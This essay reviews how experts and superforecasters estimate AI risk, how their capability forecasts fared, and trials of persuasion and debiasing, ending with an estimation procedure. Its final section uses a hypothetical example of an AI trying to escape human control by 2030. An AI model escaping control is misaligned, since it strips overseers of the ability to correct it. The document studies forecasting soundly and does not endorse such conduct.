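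The groups nearly agreed about the next thousand years. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad. They still disagreed about how often AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace some of this disagreement to different starting points. Sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants began from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. Sceptics also put less trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. Eight weeks of discussion may be too short to change such general habits of thought, and the researchers had chosen people who disagreed strongly. They published the work in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*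 (2025).

Scientists in other fields do not reliably change one another's minds either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants in adversarial collaborations reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated.

### AI milestones that came early

By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI advances that later occurred.

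| Achievement | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress every time, and superforecasters did so by more. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the median superforecaster expected AI to win an olympiad gold in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030.

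All four results depended on how fast language models improved, so one wrong belief about that could have caused all four mistakes. The participants also stopped revising their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and investors began to put large sums into such models.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering in their own fields, and both were much more accurate than members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

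### A famous problem in mathematics

One milestone in AI Impacts' 2023 survey of researchers was solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. Grace and colleagues report that the researchers' combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of doing this within 27 years, or by about 2050.

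On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026). The computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

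The solution came less than three years after the survey. If the chance had been the same every year, a 50% chance by 2050 would have meant a probability of 1 − 0.5^(3/27), or about 7%, of a solution within three years. The result should therefore have surprised the researchers, though they had not ruled it out.

A more recent group of experts was also surprised. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel of 339 experts whom the Institute surveys regularly. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. The experts answered in August and September 2025, only a year before OpenAI's result.

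Experts who gave high figures often cited a remark by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes. Those who gave low figures often doubted that current AI could produce the deep new ideas required. Many also pointed out that the Clay institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, so they thought 2027 was almost impossible whatever AI achieved. Their low figures are therefore weaker evidence that they underestimated AI. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes OpenAI's credit for the method, but this matters less because the question also counted substantial help from AI.

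### Exponential growth bias

Exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate a quantity that keeps multiplying, may explain these misses. Suppose something measures 1, 2 and 4 in three successive years. A person who extends the last step in a straight line adds 2 a year and expects 4 + 3 × 2 = 10 three years later. If the quantity keeps doubling, it will reach 4 × 2³ = 32. After ten years the straight line gives 24 and doubling gives 4,096.

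In *Misperception of exponential growth*, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) had people extend exponentially growing series, presented as numbers or graphs. It was not unusual for two thirds of participants to give answers below 10% of the correct value. Instructions about exponential growth did not improve their answers.

The computing power that developers use to train AI has grown exponentially for years, so the bias could have made forecasters underestimate progress. But the tournament's questions are a poor test of this, because a test score cannot keep doubling when its maximum is 100%, and a gold medal is a threshold that a system either reaches or misses.

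A better test is METR's "time horizon", the length of the software tasks that an AI can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. METR estimated in 2025 that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In April 2026, the longest horizon at which an AI succeeded 80% of the time was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that LEAP's experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters 3.5. Doubling every seven months would give

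1.5 × 2^(8.4 ÷ 7) ≈ 3.4 hours

The median forecasts thus match a continued exponential trend. They still look too low, because on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. If these forecasters made a mistake, it was to expect exponential growth to continue at the old rate, rather than to expect linear growth.

The tournament's participants did not underestimate technology in general either. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. These forecasts were 32 and 60 times the true figure of 0.01 million, whereas people with a strong exponential growth bias should have underestimated a young industry such as carbon capture. Both groups were also too optimistic about the price of hydrogen made with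 renewable electricity.

Ordinary caution is a more plausible explanation for the superforecasters' AI forecasts, though it doesn't explain their hopes about carbon capture. They earned their reputations mostly on political and economic questions that resolved within about two years, where a forecast of little change is often right. The same habit would lead them to underestimate progress in a field that was about to speed up.

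The forecasters may also have been reasonable but unlucky. After 2022, developers learned to train models to reason at length before answering, which greatly improved their mathematics, and few people could have predicted how well this would work. But bad luck is a less convincing explanation when forecasters keep erring in the same direction, as they did on the olympiad, Navier–Stokes and probably METR's time horizon.

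### Why errors about capability don't settle the risk

In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between the accuracy of people's short-run forecasts and their estimates of long-term risk. This result gives little support to the idea that people who underestimated AI's abilities have also underestimated its dangers. It is an imprecise test, though, since many of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI.

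The Institute also asked participants after the tournament how likely extinction by 2100 would be if AGI arrived by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or transform the economy to a similar degree. The Institute and Hadshar report these medians for the people who answered:

| Chance of extinction | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2100, with no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% |
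| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

Superforecasters who became certain that AGI would arrive by 2070 would therefore be about four times as worried, but their median would still be only a sixth of the experts'. The gap would grow from just under 2 percentage points to 5. Most of the disagreement is about what AGI would do, which a gold medal in mathematics does little to settle.

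Superforecasters have become much more confident about AI's abilities. In 2022, they gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed, while experts gave 9%. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panellists when most of them would agree that AGI existed, assuming this happened before 2100. The median superforecaster said 2047 and the median expert said 2050. Over the previous nine months, superforecasters had also raised their expectations of AI's effect on society about twice as much as experts had.

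*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the newest LEAP forecasts of catastrophe, made in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would kill over 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 if progress up to 2030 was slow, and a 10% chance if it was rapid. The tournament's AI experts had said 12% in 2022, without any assumption about progress. Because LEAP includes economists and policy researchers, the difference doesn't show that anyone became calmer. The new figures do show that experts can still give estimates of this size after years of watching AI advance faster than expected.

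Experts who expected more risk from rapid progress argued that it would leave society less time to adapt. Some of the other experts expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause a smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event. The median was 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

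In a LEAP survey from June and July 2026, experts also expected rapid AI progress to do more good than slow progress. Their median forecast for deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 was 500,000 with rapid progress and 1.65 million with slow progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. The panel therefore expected faster AI progress to be both more dangerous and more useful. The affect heuristic makes people less likely to hold both views.

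Fast progress can make a worried person calmer. Rosenberg and colleagues found that concerned participants would lower their estimates of the risk if AI kept improving until 2030 without showing the dangerous abilities that METR tests for. A forecaster could therefore predict every milestone correctly and still conclude that she had overestimated the risk.

### Yes-or-no forecasts and extreme events

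Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader who writes about rare events, thinks success at yes-or-no forecasts is weak evidence that a person understands extreme risks. He argues this with Bar-Yam and Cirillo in *On single point forecasts for fat-tailed variables* (2022). A quantity is fat-tailed if a few enormous events account for much of the total, as with deaths in wars and pandemics. For such quantities, the size of the event can matter far more than the chance of crossing some threshold.

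Suppose two forecasters both give a 2% chance that a pandemic will kill over a million people next year. One thinks such a pandemic would kill 2 million people on average, and the other thinks 200 million. The first therefore expects 40,000 deaths from such pandemics, and the second expects 4 million. Both will get the same score on the yes-or-no question whatever happens, so a government could not use those scores to choose between them as advisers.

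Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) that researchers designed forecasting tournaments to help intelligence analysts judge probabilities better, not to measure extreme risks. This required questions that would be settled quickly. Tetlock and his colleagues consider forecasting and Taleb's approach complementary. Forecasters try to detect real threats without raising many false alarms, while Taleb accepts many false alarms to avoid ruin. But nobody can take extreme precautions against every imaginable disaster, and anyone who chooses which disasters to guard against is relying on probabilities, even if only tacitly. Tetlock and his colleagues also concede that it is unclear what superforecasters can contribute to judging extreme risks.

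Taleb's point about size applies less to human extinction than to most disasters, because extinction kills everyone by definition. It applies more to LEAP's question about harmful events, which treats 50 deaths and 50 million deaths alike. Researchers can recover some of the missing information by asking about several thresholds. In the adversarial collaboration, the median sceptic gave a 1% chance that AI would kill over 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, about eight times the sceptics' final figure for an existential catastrophe. Their answers about existential catastrophe alone would therefore understate how much danger they saw in AI.

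## Trials of persuasion and correction

Researchers can test whether an argument changes people's minds by asking them the same question before and after they hear it. To test whether it improves their judgement, researchers also need to know the correct answer, and nobody knows it for the risk of extinction from AI. Trials on AI questions therefore mostly measure persuasion, and the best evidence about correcting errors comes from other topics.

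### A book talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He summarised its argument in about 13 minutes, then discussed it for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard. Kestin raised objections, and Soares then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the audience's opinions before and after the event.

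About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which overstates the change because the median could only move by a whole range. Most people (61%) chose the same range both times, and the mean, calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

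| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

If newcomers are learning something, they should change their minds most, since people who already know the arguments have taken them into account. But newcomers are also least able to spot what a speaker leaves out, so a sceptical speaker might have lowered their estimates just as easily. The survey asked about familiarity only after the event, and some people surprised by the talk may have concluded that they had known little beforehand, which would exaggerate the pattern.

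The audience's average confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and by 0.80 points among those who had known only a little. Kestin and Soares see this as a sign that people had updated their beliefs and gained clarity. But greater confidence doesn't show that their new estimates were more accurate, because a persuasive talk can also make people surer of a wrong answer.

The speaker co-wrote the study, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Before the talk, their median estimate was already about ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Random changes of mind can't easily explain the result, since 29 people raised their estimates and only 6 lowered them. But the study had no control group, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from the arguments and how much from social pressure to agree with the speaker,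 a possibility Kestin and Soares acknowledge. A better test would have a worried speaker and a sceptical one address two audiences in opposite orders. If newcomers in both audiences moved towards the view of whoever spoke last, the talks would be persuading them without bringing them closer to any one answer.

### Arguments with and without replies

Katja Grace and Nathan Young of AI Impacts tested written arguments on about 570 Americans in four polls, reported in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* (Grace and Young, 2024). They asked people for their p(doom), showed them one of eleven arguments, and asked again. In the first poll, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. In the largest poll, which left out the counterarguments, 20% raised their estimates and 15% lowered them, and the average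 rose by only 1.3 percentage points.

The counterarguments therefore seem to have mattered more than the arguments. The comparison is rough, because Grace and Young did not randomly assign people to see the counterarguments, and they call the project "small and scrappy". Some changed answers may not have been changes of mind. People who answered with a slider changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice.

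One of the eleven arguments was a control, which was only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, although it was among the worst at raising their p(doom). They may have thought it a good argument about music. The argument from expert opinion did worst of all. A reader pointed out that it suggested experts put the risk at around 5%, so people who started with a higher figure may reasonably have lowered it.

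An experiment on conspiracy theories shows how researchers could separate the effect of facts from that of rhetoric. In *Just the Facts* (2026), people discussed a conspiracy theory with an AI. When the AI gave relevant facts and counterarguments without trying to persuade, belief fell by 11.6 points on average, an effect size (*d*) of 0.57. An effect size compares a change with how much people vary, and psychologists usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Belief fell much less when the AI tried to persuade people without evidence or reasoned counterarguments.

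Researchers could compare a talk about AI risk with a similar version that leaves out the facts. If both were equally persuasive, researchers could learn little about the evidence from the audience's change of mind. If the facts made the talk more persuasive, the change would look more reasonable, though a speaker can still mislead people by choosing which true facts to mention.

### Considering the opposite

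Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, found that telling people to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. In one experiment people judged new evidence on social issues, and in the other they tested their impressions of someone's personality. Bias also fell when the materials made the opposite possibility more noticeable without telling people to think about it.

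People who want to be fair may not know what they are doing wrong, so a specific task is more useful to them. For example, someone reading a reassuring or alarming safety test of an AI system could ask whether she would trust the same method if it had given the opposite result.

These experiments measured whether people treated the two sides more evenly. They did not use questions with known answers, so they do not show that people became more accurate. Even-handed treatment of the evidence can also make a forecast worse if the evidence favours one side and people stop noticing.

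### Training forecasters

The Good Judgment Project tested whether training improved forecasts of real events. It competed in a forecasting tournament funded by the American intelligence agencies, with questions such as whether Russia would test a missile by a certain date. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) describe how the project randomly assigned forecasters to about 45 minutes of training or none. Those given probability training learned to look for comparable past cases, average several estimates, and watch for errors such as overconfidence and base rate neglect.

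The project scored forecasts with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question,

Brier score = 2 × (*p* − *x*)²

where *p* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 90% scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.5.

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that training improved forecasters' scores by 6% to 12% in each of four years. In the first year, the average score was 0.42 without training and 0.38 with probability training, where lower is better. If a forecaster missed by the same amount on every yes-or-no question, these scores would mean missing by 46 and 44 percentage points. The improvement is modest, but the training took less than an hour, and trained forecasters were still ahead at the end of a tournament that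 lasted about nine months. The improvement also carried over to a wide range of political and economic questions.

Selecting good forecasters and putting them in teams helped much more than training did. In the second year, for forecasts made midway through the time a question was open, untrained people working alone scored 0.39 and trained people working alone scored 0.36, where lower scores are better. Superforecasters, who were the top 2% from the first year and now worked in teams, scored 0.19.

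*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* reports that forecasters were overconfident by 3% on average, and that training and teamwork together reduced this to 1%.

Chang and colleagues asked trained forecasters in the fourth year which principles they had used, to find out which part of the training was most useful. Forecasts based on comparison classes (also called reference classes) tended to be the most accurate. This is only a correlation, and better forecasters may be more likely to use comparison classes. The finding is also hard to apply to AI risk, which has no agreed comparison class. The training might still help people make short-term forecasts about AI.

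### One-session training against biases

Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, tried to reduce particular biases with a single session. They randomly assigned people to watch a 30-minute video or play a detective game for about an hour. Both explained the biases and suggested ways to avoid them, but only the game gave people practice and feedback on how biased their decisions had been. Across two experiments, 481 people completed the session, and 388 took another test eight or twelve weeks later. The table shows the effect sizes for four biases and for the bias blind spot, the belief that one is less biased than others.

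| Bias | Game, same day | Game, weeks later | Video, same day | Video, weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias blind spot | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Confirmation bias | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Anchoring | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Representativeness | 1.51 | 1.05 | 1.80 | 1.09 |
| Social projection | 1.11 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.14 |

Most of these effects are medium or large. The effect of the training on projection faded faster than most of the others, and the video's effect had almost disappeared after twelve weeks. The training also dealt with projection onto other people, so a player who learns that strangers may not share her tastes might not apply that lesson to a chatbot.

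The game covered only three of the six forms of confirmation bias that Morewedge and colleagues measured. Eight weeks later, players still showed less bias on the three forms it taught (an effect of 0.24) and on the three it didn't (0.65). The training may therefore have taught them something general. But everyone in the experiments received some training, so we can't rule out that people improved partly because they had taken similar tests before. This doesn't affect the comparison between the game and the video, which favoured the game overall.

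In the first experiment, people who watched the video became better at recognising and naming biases than people who played the game, but they remained more biased. This shows that people can learn what a bias is without learning to avoid it. It does not establish Yudkowsky's stronger warning that knowing about biases can be dangerous.

*Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) tested whether the game still helped when nobody mentioned bias. In the study, 290 business students in Paris did a class exercise based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. Each student, as head of a racing team, had to decide whether to enter a race. The payoffs made racing tempting, but anyone who compared two charts carefully could see that the engine was almost certain to fail in the cold.

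Among students who had already played the game, 58.8% chose to race, compared with 72.2% of those who had not. Sellier and colleagues describe trained students as 29% less likely to make the wrong choice, but the drop from 72.2% to 58.8% is a reduction of about 19%. Students who had played six or seven weeks earlier did slightly worse than those who had played within the previous 11 days, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

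Students had picked their own training dates, so the better decision-makers might have signed up earlier. But the gap was at least as large among the 94 students who played within three days before or after the exercise, who were probably more alike. In that group, 48% of trained students and 73% of untrained ones chose to race.

Trained students made better decisions but were less confident in them. Confidence can therefore fall as accuracy rises, which is a further reason not to treat the Harvard audience's growing confidence as a sign of better judgement. However, the cautious choice in this exercise was also the right one. Sellier and colleagues found that lower confidence did not explain the improvement, but it would be useful to repeat the experiment with a problem in which caution was the mistake. Training that only made people more cautious could make their estimates of AI risk less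 accurate.

### Encouraging people to consider several solutions

Binary thinking might be easier to correct if people saw that a problem had several causes or solutions. *How does framing influence preference for multiple solutions to societal problems?* (Wu, Kremen and Zhao, 2023) tested this on 1,432 Americans. Participants read about eight problems, including climate change, homelessness and police reform. Some read about each problem's many causes, some about its many effects and some about its many solutions, while a control group read neutral facts. For each problem, they could choose either of two opposed solutions, a combination of several, or neither.

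None of the descriptions made a clear difference. On average, the control group chose several solutions for 4.6 of the eight problems, and the other three groups did so for 4.2 to 4.6. The descriptions did not affect dichotomous thinking either. All four groups averaged about 4.2 out of 6 on the Dichotomous Thinking Inventory, which participants completed at the end.

People with higher scores on the inventory were slightly less likely to choose several solutions, with correlations between −0.10 and −0.13. Wu and colleagues suggest that reducing dichotomous thinking might therefore help. But even if the trait causes the preference, a correlation of −0.12 means that lowering someone's score by one standard deviation would increase the number of problems for which they chose several solutions by only about a third of a problem on average.

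People who considered the problems more severe were more likely to want several solutions, so concern and binary thinking don't necessarily go together. None of the eight problems involved AI, but the result suggests that telling people AI poses many kinds of risk may not be enough to stop them choosing between, say, safety research and work on present harms.

### A procedure for estimating AI risk

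Researchers have tried changing the format of answers to AI questions, presenting arguments and organising long debates. Some answers changed, but Field's short readings had no clear effect on experts, and four months of debate in the 2022 tournament barely narrowed the gap between the groups. The trials of considering the opposite, forecasting training and debiasing games were all about subjects other than AI. Davies and Roy-Stang recommend remedies for bias about AI but have not tested them.

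Someone estimating the risk can still combine the more promising methods. The table shows how far the evidence for each step applies to AI risk.

| Step | Evidence from other subjects | For AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Start from several comparison classes | Linked to more accurate political forecasts | Untested |
| Answer as a percentage and as "1 in X" | Some formats seem to work better for rare events with known frequencies | Tested: the format changes answers, but nobody knows which is more accurate |
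| State a range | Part of a training course that improved political forecasts | Untested as a remedy |
| Write the opposing case | Considering the opposite made people more even-handed | Untested, though debaters have summarised each other's views |
| Name what would change the estimate | Not tested separately in these trials | Tried in a debate, with no measure of accuracy |

Suppose someone estimates at first that the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 10%. She writes down exactly what would count as a catastrophe, then tries several comparison classes to see how much her estimate depends on which one she uses.

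She then answers again in the form "1 in X". If she writes "1 in 200", her two answers differ by a factor of 20, and she has to decide which is closer to what she believes. It may help her to know that 1 in 200 is roughly the chance of rolling three sixes with three dice, although any example can anchor her answer.

Next she writes down the lowest and highest figures she would still find reasonable. In the Good Judgment Project's scenario training, forecasters similarly considered the best and worst cases and set a range that should contain the outcome 95% of the time. That training improved scores by 11%, but it had several other parts, so the range may not have caused the improvement. She should write her own range instead of choosing one from a list, because Grace and Young found that people gave lower estimates when they chose from buttons showing ranges.

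Someone whose estimate is 10% can consider the opposing case in both directions by writing the best argument she knows for 1% and the best one for 50%. She should also re-examine the arguments for her own figure. In the racing exercise, trained students gave fewer reasons for racing than untrained ones, but not clearly more reasons against it, so the training may have helped because students dropped weak arguments for the tempting choice.

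Finally, she names some evidence that would change her mind and uses the formula for cruxes to check that her answers are consistent. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that, by 2030, an AI will try to escape human control in a way that would raise her estimate to 20%, her estimate should fall to about 5.7% if that doesn't happen.

To test whether the whole procedure improves forecasts, researchers could randomly assign half of a group to use it on questions about AI that will resolve within a year. The Good Judgment Project detected the effect of its training with roughly 100 to 200 people in each group, so the experiment would not need to be very large. It should include some questions on which people tend to expect too much of AI and others on which they expect too little. Otherwise, a procedure that simply raised or lowered everyone's estimates could look like an improvement.
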